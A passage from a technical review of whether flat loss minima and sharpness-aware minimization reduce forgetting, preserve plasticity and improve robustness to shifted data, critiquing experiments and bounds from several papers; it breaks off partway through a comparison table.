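One epoch of SAM takes about as much compute as two epochs of AdamW. AdamW forgot almost as much after one epoch as after two, so SAM's advantage can't be explained by its smaller number of updates. The results were similar for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, whose score fell from 61.54 to 52.21 with AdamW but was 61.99 with SAM. The score of the much smaller TinyLlama hardly changed with either optimizer, so there was almost no forgetting for SAM to prevent.

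The large differences in forgetting between the Llama 2 models may arise partly because the models trained with SAM learned less during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues did not compare models at equal fine-tuning loss, and they checked learning only with HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, which test common sense and truthfulness. The scores were nearly equal, at 48.74 with SAM and 48.52 without, but these tests don't show how well a model learned reasoning from Open-Platypus or mathematics from MetaMathQA.

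The evidence that flatness was responsible is also weak. Li and colleagues measured the loss surfaces of three models fine-tuned on increasingly different data. The average of their three measures of sharpness rose from 74.6 to 76.1 and then 78.5, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.5% to 33.5% and then 23.3%. They took these measurements after the forgetting had happened, so the forgetting could have caused the sharpness. They also didn't check whether SAM had made any model flatter.

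#### Sequences of tasks

When a network learns many tasks in a row, SAM can flatten the loss on each task before the next one begins. Bian and colleagues (2024), in *Make Continual Learning Stronger via C-Flat*, designed a stronger version of SAM for this setting. C-Flat minimizes

max L(θ′) + φρ max ‖∇L(θ′)‖,

where both maxima cover all points θ′ within a distance ρ of the current weights. The first term is the goal of SAM, and the second penalizes the steepest slope nearby, with a strength set by φ.

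At an exact minimum with top eigenvalue λ_max, SAM's term adds about ½ρ²λ_max to the loss, and C-Flat's slope term adds another φρ²λ_max. With φ = 2, C-Flat therefore penalizes the top eigenvalue five times as strongly as SAM does. Increasing SAM's radius would have nearly the same effect, so a fair test of the slope term would have to compare C-Flat with SAM at several radii.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Sharpness-Aware Optimization for Stability Gap Reduction*, Sycheva (2025) tested C-Flat on handwritten digits rotated by 0, then 160, then 80 degrees. The networks trained on each rotation for 1,000 steps. Their accuracy on the first rotation dropped whenever training added a new one, then recovered, apparently because the old images stayed in the training data. The experiment therefore measured a temporary loss of accuracy more than lasting forgetting.

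| Training method | Drop at first switch (percentage points) | Drop at second switch (percentage points) | Final accuracy on first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 6.29 | 4.21 | 95.42% |
| C-Flat with gradient descent | 4.61 | 3.08 | 95.04% |
| Adam | 15.81 | 4.48 | 96.36% |
| C-Flat with Adam | 12.18 | 3.87 | 96.69% |
| Entropy-Adam | 23.26 | 6.68 | 97.24% |

C-Flat gave smaller drops in all four comparisons, but the differences were at most about 1.5 standard errors. Final accuracy was about the same with and without it. Entropy-Adam, which favours regions where the average loss nearby is low, made the drops much larger but ended with the highest accuracy. Two methods that aim for flatness can therefore affect temporary forgetting in opposite ways.

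Larger tests of C-Flat on photographs have been more favourable. *C-Flat++* (2025) reports improvements from adding C-Flat to seven methods for learning tasks in sequence, on four image collections. *A Faster Path to Continual Learning* (2026) analysed the updates during training and found that SAM's part of the objective played a dominant role throughout, which suggests that much of C-Flat's benefit may come from SAM.

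#### Reinforcement learning

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applied SAM to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. This training makes the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but it can also make rare correct solutions so unlikely that the model no longer finds them even in hundreds of attempts. This loss is a form of forgetting, although the training data come from much the same domain as the tests.

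Li and colleagues used SAM in instruction tuning two years before Kim and colleagues called their own method the first attempt to use it in the post-training of language models. Post-training means any training after pretraining, which includes instruction tuning, so the claim is incorrect. Kim and colleagues might still be the first to use SAM in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Kim and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights using GRPO, a standard method that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. Flat-RLVR replaced some of the ordinary training steps with SAM steps. The base model could solve 64.0% of the benchmark problems. After ordinary GRPO, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the benchmark problems but could solve another 5.4% that it couldn't before. With Flat-RLVR, it lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%. Kim and colleagues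 describe the 6.3% loss as a share of the problems the base model could solve, but their table gives shares of all problems. As shares of the problems the base model could solve, the losses are 9.8% with ordinary GRPO and 4.4% with Flat-RLVR.

A model trained with Flat-RLVR solved 67.3% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 64.8% for one trained with ordinary GRPO. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it was in the same direction with two other training methods, in a model from another family, and in a model with three billion weights.

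The drawback is clearer in a test on short programming tasks. The base model solved 91.5% of the tasks within 256 attempts. That share fell to 85.6% after ordinary GRPO but only to 89.6% after Flat-RLVR. In single attempts, ordinary GRPO raised the success rate from 42.3% to 56.7%, while Flat-RLVR raised it to 54.5%. The model trained with SAM therefore kept more of the range of tasks it could solve but improved somewhat less at what the training rewarded. Using SAM more often in the mathematics runs strengthened both effects.

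Unlike Li and colleagues, Kim and colleagues checked that their method had found a flatter region. Random noise in the weights raised the training loss by 0.44 after ordinary GRPO and by 0.06 after Flat-RLVR. The check used the reinforcement learning loss, so it doesn't show that the model's older abilities became less sensitive to weight changes. Other changes in the SAM steps, such as subtracting the mean from each gradient, may also have contributed to the results. A SAM step took only slightly longer than an ordinary one (90.6 seconds versus 90.2), presumably because generating the answers takes up most of the time.

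### How much of the gain comes from flatness

The evidence that flatness reduces forgetting is strongest for the small models that Watts and colleagues pretrained. SAM, higher peak learning rates and shorter decays all reduced forgetting and made the models less sensitive to noise and rounding. SAM and higher peak rates also lowered the directional curvature of the web-text loss along the path of fine-tuning on code. Because the three methods work in different ways, their similar effects suggest that flatness has something to do with forgetting.

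It's harder to tell how much of the 80% reduction in forgetting flatness explains. If the weights had moved equally far in both models, SAM would have had to cut directional curvature by 80% as well for the second-order formula to account for the reduction. But the formula usually overestimated forgetting, and by more for AdamW than for SAM, so a large difference in measured curvature could correspond to a smaller difference in actual forgetting.

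SAM may also help by changing which features a model learns, as it did in image networks. A higher learning rate can change features too. A language model with different features might need smaller weight changes to learn code, or might store its knowledge of web text in parts of the network that training on code doesn't affect. Comparing models at equal pretraining loss doesn't rule out these possibilities.

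The MusicPile result shows why low sharpness measured without reference to a task isn't enough to predict less forgetting. The same OLMo-2 checkpoint forgot less after three kinds of fine-tuning but apparently not after MusicPile, possibly because SAM flattened the loss more along the directions used for mathematics and instructions than along those used for music. Watts and colleagues measured directional curvature only for 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code, so we can't tell from their data whether this is right. Measuring it in OLMo-2 along the MetaMath and MusicPile updates would test this directly. If the curvature had fallen equally along both, flatness could not explain the difference in forgetting.

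The evidence is weaker for SAM during fine-tuning. The curvature argument gives little reason to expect much benefit from flattening only the new loss, and the large gains Li and colleagues found came from comparing models that may not have learned equally well. SAM may still be useful at that stage, but it is unclear why.

### What researchers have yet to test

Watts and colleagues used SAM throughout pretraining only in models with up to 150 million weights. In a larger model, they used it for about 1% of the training tokens. Yano and colleagues tested models with up to eight billion weights, but they left out learning-rate decay instead of using SAM. It is therefore unknown whether SAM would help as much in the largest current models.

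Watts and colleagues also list adapters, preference training and reinforcement learning as open questions. Adapters such as LoRA restrict the directions in which a model can move. If they already avoid the steep directions, a flatter starting point may add little. Preference training teaches a model to favour one response over another, and its updates could go in a direction that no existing experiment covered. Flat-RLVR doesn't answer the question for reinforcement learning, because it flattens the loss during that stage, not before it.

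Replaying old data during fine-tuning is the obvious alternative to training for flatness, but few experiments compare the two. Li and colleagues did so for Llama 2 fine-tuned on Open-Platypus. The average score was 45.22 with ordinary fine-tuning, 48.09 with replay and 52.23 with SAM. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning gave 51.04 with almost no extra computation. Combining SAM with replay gave 51.11, better than replay alone but worse than SAM alone.

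This comparison used one data set, and the benefit of replay depends on how much old data the mixture contains and how closely that data matches the tests. A more useful comparison would vary the share of old data and measure forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss, with and without SAM in pretraining.

SAM and replay also require extra computation from different people. A developer who uses SAM for 50 billion tokens does roughly as much extra computation as training on another 50 billion would take, but everyone who later fine-tunes the model can benefit. Someone who fine-tunes on 50 million new tokens and wants old data to make up a fifth of the mixture needs only 12.5 million extra tokens, so the developer's extra computation is about as much as replay would add across 4,000 such runs. Replay requires suitable old data, however, and developers often don't publish their pretraining text.

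## Whether flatter models learn a new domain more easily

Flatness would be less useful for reducing forgetting if it also made new domains harder to learn, and the literature seems to disagree about whether it does. Some researchers have linked sharp loss landscapes to loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on one task after another gradually becomes unable to learn new ones. But Rofin and colleagues describe sharper pretrained models as "more prone to learning new and forgetting old features", which suggests that sharpness may help learning. Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify which loss is sharp and in how many directions.

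### How networks lose plasticity

*Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studied the problem in reinforcement learning. The networks learned to predict the total future reward of each action, and part of the training target came from an older copy of the network. Whenever training updated that copy, the targets changed and the network had to overwrite some of its predictions. In these simple environments, the network saw an image from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and chose one of ten actions. In the easiest version, it received a reward if the action matched the image's class.

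To measure plasticity, Lyle and colleagues paused training every 5,000 steps and trained a copy of the network for 2,000 steps to fit a random function of the same images. If ℓ is the loss for such a function and θ* the weights after those 2,000 steps, the plasticity of the starting weights θ is

P(θ) = b − E[ℓ(θ*)],

where b is a fixed baseline and the average covers ten random functions. Plasticity has fallen if copies of a later checkpoint end with a higher loss than copies of an early one. This is a harsh test, because features learned earlier are of little use for fitting random targets. A language model that moves from web text to code can reuse much of what it knows.

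Copies of later checkpoints could still reduce the loss and did not get stuck at a high plateau, but they learned more slowly and less steadily. Because training lasted only 2,000 steps, slower learning also led to a worse final result.

Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents to test several popular explanations for plasticity loss, such as growing weights and inactive units. Each quantity they plotted correlated with higher plasticity in some environments and lower plasticity in others, so none could be the general cause. They then compared gradient descent with a random walk that took steps of the same length. For both, they computed the Hessian of a loss for fitting random changes to the network's outputs. Its top eigenvalue grew in both cases, but the largest eigenvalues grew much faster under gradient descent. Training therefore sharpened the loss on new tasks, and by more than the random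 walk did.

Adding layer normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, preserved more plasticity. In convolutional networks it also kept the Hessian's top eigenvalue from rising. It improved scores across a benchmark of 57 Atari games, but Lyle and colleagues found no obvious relation there between the Hessian's eigenvalues and how well an agent played.

Some loss of plasticity has little to do with curvature. In one experiment, a network memorized random labels for 5,000 images, and then the labels were changed. The gradients grew sharply, but the Adam optimizer's running estimate of their size lagged behind, so its steps were far too long and disabled most of the hidden units. Changing two of Adam's settings prevented this.

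### Too little curvature in most directions

A high top eigenvalue slows learning mainly because it limits the learning rate for every other direction. Suppose the loss on a new task has a curvature of 100 along one axis and 1 along another. Gradient descent diverges along the steep axis if the learning rate is above 0.02. At 0.01, it reaches the minimum along the steep axis in one step but needs about 230 steps to cover 90% of the distance along the gentle one. If the curvature were 100 along both axes, one step would be enough, so the slowdown comes from the difference between the two curvatures.

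Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) argue in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* that the top eigenvalue is too coarse a measure. They use the effective rank of the Hessian, which is the smallest number of eigenvalues whose absolute values make up more than 99% of the total. Two Hessians can have the same top eigenvalue but different effective ranks. If a Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 100, its effective rank is 10. If it has one eigenvalue of 100 and nine of 0.1, the first makes up 99.1% of the total, so the effective rank is 1.

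They measured the effective rank at the start of each new task, using the loss on that task. The tasks came from four benchmarks: MNIST with shuffled pixels, MNIST with random labels, CIFAR-10 with random labels, and a sequence of 500 pairs of ImageNet classes. The MNIST networks had three hidden layers of 256 units and trained for 40,000 updates per task. On all four benchmarks, the error at the end of a task rose over the sequence as the effective rank fell. Training longer on each task delayed this but did not prevent it.

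A regularizer that kept the distribution of the weights close to the initial one preserved both curvature and plasticity. Still, the evidence mainly shows that the two decline together. Lewandowski and colleagues say it is unclear why networks lose directions of curvature. They also had to estimate the Hessian's rank from the gradients of individual examples. In a network small enough to check, the estimate followed the true trend but became less accurate on later tasks.

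Effective rank is also hard to interpret because it depends on each eigenvalue's share of the total. If ten eigenvalues are all 1 and one rises to 1,000, the effective rank falls from 10 to 1, although no direction has become flatter. The growing eigenvalues that Lyle and colleagues observed and the falling rank could therefore be the same change measured in two ways.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, avoid this ambiguity by counting the eigenvalues above a fixed threshold. They derive the threshold from a simplified network whose output is linear in its trainable weights. There, each step with learning rate η multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, so after K steps the remaining share is

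(1 − ηλ)ᴷ.

With a learning rate η of 0.01 and K = 1,000 steps, training leaves less than 0.01% of the error in a direction with eigenvalue 1 and 90% in a direction with eigenvalue 0.01. To reduce the error in a direction to a share γ of its starting value, the eigenvalue must be at least about ln(1/γ)/(ηK). A network with few eigenvalues above that level can learn a new task within K steps only if nearly all of its error lies in those few directions.

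Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary convolutional networks trained on pairs of ImageNet classes. At the start of the 50th task, the Hessian had many clearly positive eigenvalues. By the 300th, most were close to zero and only a few were clearly larger. Networks with more eigenvalues above a threshold reached higher test accuracy. The networks lost plasticity because the loss on each new task became too flat in most directions.

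To prevent the collapse, they combined a penalty on large weights with a reward for features that vary in many directions. The combination preserved plasticity on all four benchmarks, including one in which a simulated ant walks on ground whose friction keeps changing. The feature reward alone failed on all four, while the weight penalty alone failed only on the ImageNet pairs. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the weights small, which affects more than curvature.

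### Training for flatness on a sequence of tasks

If sharpness caused the loss of plasticity, training for flatness should prevent it. Koster and Kukla (2024), in *Neural Network Plasticity and Loss Sharpness*, tested this with SAM and with a direct penalty on the gradient norm. They trained small networks on 100 versions of MNIST, each with its pixels shuffled differently, and separately on all 45 pairs of digits. After each task they measured test accuracy on that task, averaged over ten runs.

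Neither method gave a clear benefit over stochastic gradient descent. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy changed by less than 0.0005 per task with every method. At 0.01, accuracy with SAM fell by 0.0042 per task on the shuffled images and 0.0061 on the pairs, compared with 0.0003 and 0.0004 with stochastic gradient descent.

If an accuracy of 1 means every answer is correct, SAM's decline on the shuffled images adds up to about 42 percentage points over 100 tasks. A decline that large is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all methods had similar accuracy on that sequence. The paper's SAM objective also includes a penalty of strength 0.1 on the size of the weights, and this penalty may have hurt accuracy by itself.

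This is weak evidence against a role for sharpness. The networks lost so little plasticity under ordinary training that there was almost nothing for either method to prevent, and Koster and Kukla didn't measure whether either method had made the networks flatter. In addition, SAM flattens the loss on the current task, whereas the plasticity argument concerns the curvature of the loss on the next task.

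### Flatness at equal pretraining loss

Pretrained language models usually face one change of domain, or a few, rather than hundreds. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared models that had all reached the lowest possible pretraining loss on simplified data sets. The flatter models generally did better on later tasks.

Liu and colleagues produced these differences by continuing pretraining after the loss had converged, using larger models, and changing the training algorithm. They also proved that the noise from small batches pushes stochastic gradient descent towards flatter minima. This would explain why a model could keep improving for later tasks after its pretraining loss had stopped falling. But a larger model or a different algorithm can also produce different features, so the correlation doesn't show that flatness itself made the models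 easier to adapt.

Experiments on more realistic language models had similar results. When forgetting was equal, the models that Watts and colleagues pretrained with SAM had learned more of the new domain. Yano and colleagues got their best fine-tuned models by leaving out learning-rate decay.

Properties of a pretrained model other than flatness could also help it learn a new domain. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that stronger weight decay during pretraining led to larger gains from fine-tuning. Some models that performed worse before fine-tuning performed better after it. They link the effect to representations that a linear classifier can separate more easily, changes in the attention matrices, and less overfitting. Any of these could help a model learn without making its loss flatter.

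### Whether the results conflict

Rofin and colleagues found that the features of sharper checkpoints changed faster, but these checkpoints also overshot the lowest loss more often. A model can therefore change its features quickly while making poor progress on the task, so these results do not show that sharper models learn a new task better.

A parabola shows why sharpness can both speed up learning and slow it down. One step of gradient descent multiplies the loss by (1 − ηh)², where h is the curvature of the new loss and η the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the results are:

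| Curvature of the new loss | Share of the loss left after one step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 81% |
| 100 | 0% |
| 190 | 81% |
| 210 | 121% |

Increasing the curvature speeds up learning until the curvature reaches 100, then slows it, and above 200 the loss grows. A study could therefore find that sharper models learn faster if its learning rate is low, or slower if it is high. With its own best learning rate, each of the four models would reach the minimum in one step.

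The studies also measured the curvature of different losses over different numbers of tasks:

| Study | Loss whose curvature they measured | Changes of task | What counted as learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyle and colleagues | Random new targets | Repeated changes of target | Training loss after 2,000 steps |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | The next task | Up to 500 | Training error at the end of each task |
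| Prakash and colleagues | The next task | Up to more than 1,000 | Accuracy after a fixed amount of training |
| Koster and Kukla | None | 45 or 100 | Test accuracy at the end of each task |
| Liu and colleagues | Pretraining | One | Performance on later tasks |
| Rofin and colleagues | Predictions on pretraining text | One | Changes in loss and features per step |

A model's loss could easily be flat on web text and still have plenty of usable curvature on code. That would be the best combination, because the model could learn code quickly without forgetting much about web text. The findings about losses on old and new domains are therefore compatible, though no experiment here measured both curvatures in the same language model.

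The number of changes also matters, since networks in the plasticity experiments often learned their first few tasks well and failed only later. Lyle and colleagues contrast their results with the pretraining of large models, which tends to make later learning easier. A language model pretrained once may be far from the collapse that Prakash and colleagues describe, even if it is much sharper than it was earlier in training.

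### Easing the switch to new data

How well a sharp model learns may also depend on how abruptly its training changes. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, replace the usual sudden switch with a gradual one. At the start of fine-tuning, the model trains on

(1 − α)L_old + αL_new,

and α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps. After that, training continues on the new loss alone. Despite its name, loss smoothing doesn't make either loss flatter.

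Patil and colleagues tested a gradual switch between tasks on sequences of 100 tasks, made from CIFAR-10 by shuffling either the pixels or the labels. The networks reached higher accuracy on each new task than with an abrupt switch, and the advantage grew later in the sequence. Accuracy on the training images also rose, so the networks had become easier to train. Keeping some of the old task's loss throughout each new task made the results much worse.

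They also replaced the old data with the penalty from elastic weight consolidation. This was much less effective, and they suspect that the penalty approximates the old loss well only for the first few steps. The second-order formula for forgetting also becomes inaccurate when the weights move far.

Loss smoothing also worked on the OLMo-1B checkpoints in which Springer and colleagues had found catastrophic overtraining. When training switched abruptly to instruction data, later checkpoints again produced worse fine-tuned models. With loss smoothing, performance held steady or improved with longer pretraining, and the last checkpoint gave the best single result on one of the two instruction sets. Mixing in a constant share of pretraining data also helped.

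Patil and colleagues didn't measure sharpness, but the last checkpoint was probably among the sharpest, because its learning rate had fallen furthest. If so, a sharp model can still learn a new domain well when training introduces the domain gradually. This requires some extra computation at the start and access to the old data or a good substitute.

Protecting a model's old abilities can also help it learn new ones. In another experiment, Patil and colleagues took an image model pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, one style at a time. An abrupt switch quickly destroyed its accuracy on ImageNet. Loss smoothing preserved much more of that accuracy and made the model slightly better at the new style.

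## Whether flatness protects against unfamiliar data

Flatness is a poor predictor of how well a frozen model performs on unfamiliar inputs. In large comparisons of trained networks, sharpness usually had little or no relation to accuracy on shifted data, and sometimes the sharper networks did better. The theoretical case for flatness is also weaker here than for forgetting, because the weights stay the same. Some changes to an input have the same effect as a change to the weights, but this equivalence is too narrow to give the theory much support.

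### When a change of input acts like a change of weights

The first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If x changes by δ, the result changes by Wδ. Leaving x alone and adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to the weights has the same effect:

(W + Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²)x = Wx + Wδ = W(x + δ),

because xᵀx = ‖x‖². The later layers receive the same numbers either way, so the loss on this input is also the same. The weight change has size ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. If no weight change of that size raises the loss on x by much, the input change can't either.

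However, the weight change that matches a shift in the input depends on the input x. Suppose a unit has weights (3, 1), and every input shifts by 0.1 in its first coordinate, which raises the unit's output by 0.3. For the input (1, 0), raising the first weight by 0.3 has the same effect. For the input (0, 1), the second weight has to rise by 0.3 instead. Raising both weights matches the shift for these two inputs, but it raises the output for (1, 1) by 0.6. Flatness describes the effect of applying one weight change to all the data, but a shift in the inputs can act like a different weight change for every example.

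Flatness usually refers to the average loss, which can stay nearly constant while the loss rises on some examples and falls on others. Suppose a model has one weight w, and its loss is ½(w − 1)² on one example and ½(w + 1)² on another. The average loss has its minimum at w = 0. Moving w by 0.1 in either direction raises the average by only 0.005, because one example improves while the other gets worse. But an input change could have the same effect as setting w to −0.1 for the first example and 0.1 for the second. Both losses would then rise from 0.5 to 0.605, which is 21 times the rise in the average loss from moving w itself by 0.1.

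Some shifts do match a single weight change. If the unit also has a bias (a constant added to its output), raising the bias by 0.3 reproduces the shift for every input. Dimming every image to 70% of its brightness has the same effect as multiplying W by 0.7. An idealized version of the dark Thai clinic is therefore equivalent to a weight change, but a very large one. In their tests on images, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness by changing each weight by at most 0.2%, while the dimming changes every first-layer weight by 30%. The loss can stay flat for changes of up to 0.2% and still rise steeply well before they reach 30%.

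### A robustness guarantee with a missing term

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model fail. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tried to derive protection against such inputs from the flatness of a classifier's last layer. They used the link between inputs and weights, but applied it to the features h that the last layer receives.

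Their argument has three steps:

1. Assume that the features move at most L times as far as the input, and that the length of h is at least r. An input change of size δ then changes the features by at most a fraction Δ = Lδ/r of their length.
2. Treat this as a change to the last layer's weights W, of size at most Δ‖W‖.
3. Expand the loss on that example around the current weights. The rise is at most Δ‖W‖‖G‖ + ½Δ²B plus a small remainder, where G is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to W.

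B is the uncentred proxy for relative flatness, ‖W‖²‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²), where p is the vector of class probabilities. For a trained model at a minimum, Walter and colleagues dropped the gradient term, which left a bound that depends on B and the remainder. They used this bound to derive a radius within which the loss should not rise by more than a chosen amount.

Opazo showed that this last step is invalid. Training brings the average gradient to zero, but the gradients of individual examples can remain large and cancel out. The cross-entropy loss of a single example has no minimum at finite weights (unless its features are zero), because greater confidence in the right class always lowers the loss.

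Opazo's counterexample has two classes and three training examples, all with the input 1. Two examples belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The best possible model has weights of 0 for class 0 and ln 2 for class 1, which give class 1 a probability of 2/3. If the input of one class-1 example changes from 1 to 0.99, the loss rises by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the published expression allows. For a tolerated rise of 0.0001, the method certifies a radius of about 0.03, yet this change of 0.01 raises the loss by about 23 times that tolerance.

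The missing term accounts for nearly all of the difference. The slope of the loss at this example is (1/3) ln 2, or 0.231, so a change of 0.01 should raise the loss by 0.00231, ignoring curvature.

A three-example problem can refute a theorem without showing whether the error matters in practice. Opazo therefore tested five CIFAR-10 image classifiers on 2,048 test images, changing each image's features in the direction that raised its loss fastest. When the change was 0.1% of the features' length, the omitted term was typically about 11 times the curvature term. For changes of up to 0.3%, the actual rise in loss exceeded the curvature term for every image in every model.

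The corrected bound for a feature change d is

rise ≤ ‖d‖‖g‖ + D²‖d‖²/8,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between two rows of W. In the counterexample it gives 0.002317, and the true rise is 0.002316. The correction also gives the same answer for equivalent versions of the last layer, which the uncentred proxy does not. However, it becomes loose for larger changes. At 1% of the features' length, it was typically 38 times the actual rise. It also covers only the features, so a guarantee for images would need a reliable limit on how fast the features change with the image. And since the slope g usually dominates for small changes, the flatness of the last layer no longer has the leading role.

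#### Flat regions where the model is wrong

The experiments by Walter and colleagues don't depend on the faulty step. They trained four kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors make a classifier more confident and, by their measure, flatter. As an attack altered the images in 25 small steps, the loss rose less for the flatter versions. For the largest factors, it hardly rose at first, then increased suddenly.

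But the scaling affects only the classifier's confidence, so all these versions choose the same class for any image. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 in a two-class problem, and an attack reduces its lead to 1. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31. If all scores are ten times as large, the same attack reduces the lead from 20 to 10, and the loss rises by only 0.00005. If the attack goes further and the correct class falls behind by 1, the loss is 1.3 in the original version and 10 in the scaled one. Both versions start to misclassify the image at the same point, but the scaled version's loss stays near zero until the lead is almost gone and then grows much larger.

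Walter and colleagues also continued a stronger attack after the model had misclassified the input. Sharpness rose, peaked near the boundary between two classes, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept climbing. They call the flat region beyond the boundary the "Uncanny Valley". The proxy accounts for this flatness, since 1 − ‖p‖² is 0.5 when two classes are equally likely but only 0.002 when one of them has a probability of 0.999, whether or not that class is correct. Low sharpness at an input may therefore mean only that the model gives one class a high probability.

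Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives local but not global robustness. After Opazo's correction, even the local claim holds only if the loss is flat and the gradient on the given example is small.

The earlier study *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) had noted that flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to correlate with adversarial robustness. It instead measured the flatness of the robust loss, which is the loss on inputs that an attacker has altered. This flatness decreased as networks began to overfit, when the robust loss was still falling on training images but rising on test images. Flatness and robustness are much more directly connected here, because the altered inputs are part of the loss being measured. The result therefore gives no reason to expect robustness from a network whose loss is flat on clean images.

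### A bound for data from a new domain

Most unfamiliar data doesn't come from an attacker. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, derived a bound for ordinary changes of domain, such as a model trained on upright digits that meets tilted ones. They divide the space of possible examples into K cells. If the loss never differs by more than ε between a training example and any other point in its cell, then with probability at least 1 − q,

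L_new ≤ L_train + Md + 2ε + 3M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/q))/n).

Here L_train is the average loss on n training examples, L_new is the expected loss on the new domain, and M is the highest possible loss. The distance d adds up, over all cells, the differences between the share of training examples in each cell and the share of an equally large sample from the new domain. If the shift moves examples only within their cells, d is zero and the shift matters only through ε. Larger cells reduce d but usually increase ε.

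Sharpness comes in through a second theorem, which limits ε. It uses the measure κ = ‖w‖²tr(H), the squared length of the weights times the trace of the Hessian, and it makes several assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer of rectifier units. Their incoming weights are random and stay fixed, so only the output weights w are trained.
- Within each cell, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the example change at a limited rate b.
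- In each cell, the training example with the highest loss lies within a distance a of a point where the loss is at its lowest for that cell.

Then, with a certain probability over the random weights,

ε ≤ ½a²(cκ + 4ab/3),

where c depends on the data and the size of the network. A flatter network therefore has a lower bound on ε, and so a lower bound on its loss in the new domain.

The theorem depends heavily on its third assumption. Near a minimum of the loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the input is small, so only curvature remains. But Opazo found that this slope is important in trained classifiers. The theorem also covers a much simpler kind of network than anyone uses in practice, and it gives only an upper limit, so a sharp network could still have a small ε.

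The bound can also be too loose to be informative, even though Zou and colleagues show that it is tighter than an older one and doesn't grow with the size of the model. In one synthetic test, they used 500 training examples and set K to 1,000. With those numbers, the last term alone is about 5M, or five times the highest possible loss. It would fall below M only with more than 12 training examples per cell.

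#### What the experiments add

Zou and colleagues also tested the prediction in ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty of strength β on the size of its weights. They trained the models on 50 examples, then gradually rotated the rule that generates the answers. Models with a stronger penalty had lower sharpness κ, and their error grew less as the rule changed.

A one-weight version shows that flatness is probably not the reason. If the true weight is 1 and the inputs have an average square of 1, the trained weight is 1/(1 + β). Raising β from 0 to 1 lowers the weight from 1 to 0.5. It also raises the curvature of the penalized loss from 1 to 2, but κ falls from 1 to 0.5 because the squared weight shrinks to a quarter. When the true weight flips to −1, the squared error is 4 for the model with weight 1 and 2.25 for the model with weight 0.5. The second model does better because it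 fits the old rule less closely, which also makes it worse on the original data.

In a more realistic test on Rotated MNIST, Zou and colleagues trained each network on digits at five of six angles and tested it on the sixth without further training. They compared four training methods with six random seeds each. When the held-out angle was one of the four middle ones, flatter networks tended to be more accurate on it. This is evidence of a correlation, but the shift was mild because each of these angles lay between angles the network had seen. Zou and colleagues also had to adjust for differences in feature scale before they could put the training methods on one plot.

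### Averaging weights to find flat minima

One of the four methods was SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely), which Cha and colleagues introduced in 2021. It is the best-known attempt to use flatness to protect against changes of domain. SWAD averages the weights from every step during a late stretch of training. It selects that stretch using the loss on held-out data from the training domains, so that the average leaves out weights from before the network has converged and after it starts to overfit. The idea is that the weights move around the edges of a wide basin, so their average should be nearer its flat centre.

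In the standard tests, researchers train a network on images in several styles, such as photographs and cartoons, and test it on a style it has never seen, such as sketches. Cha and colleagues reported that SWAD beat the best earlier results by an average of 1.6 percentage points on five such collections. The gain was notable at the time because elaborate methods for unseen domains often failed to beat ordinary training.

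Flatness may not have produced the gain. Zou and colleagues point out that the theory published with SWAD did not analyse how the Hessian relates to performance on a new domain. Averaging weights also has a second effect that can be explained without flatness. Each set of weights equals the average plus a deviation, and the deviations add up to zero. If they are small enough for the outputs to change almost linearly, their effects on the outputs add up to nearly zero, so the averaged network gives nearly the average of the separate networks' outputs.

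Averaging outputs helps when the networks make different mistakes. Suppose the right score for a sketch is 1, and two networks give 1.4 and 0.7. Their average is 1.05, which is closer than either. Separate networks are likely to disagree most on unfamiliar images, so averaging could be especially useful there.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the averaged network with an ensemble, which runs the saved networks separately and averages their outputs. An ensemble has no single position in weight space, so its accuracy can't come from being at the centre of a basin. If the ensemble did as well as the averaged network on unseen styles, there would be little reason to attribute the averaged network's accuracy to flatness.

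### Comparisons across many trained models

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether flatness predicts accuracy on shifted data. They mostly used worst-case adaptive sharpness, which removes the effect of rescaling individual units, and computed it both with and without a correction for the classifier's confidence. They compared sharpness with error using a rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher error minus the share in which it has the lower error. It ranges from −1 to 1.

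| Models | What differed between them | Unfamiliar data | Relation between sharpness and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, fine-tuning learning rate | Artistic renditions, sketches and difficult photographs | Close to zero or negative |
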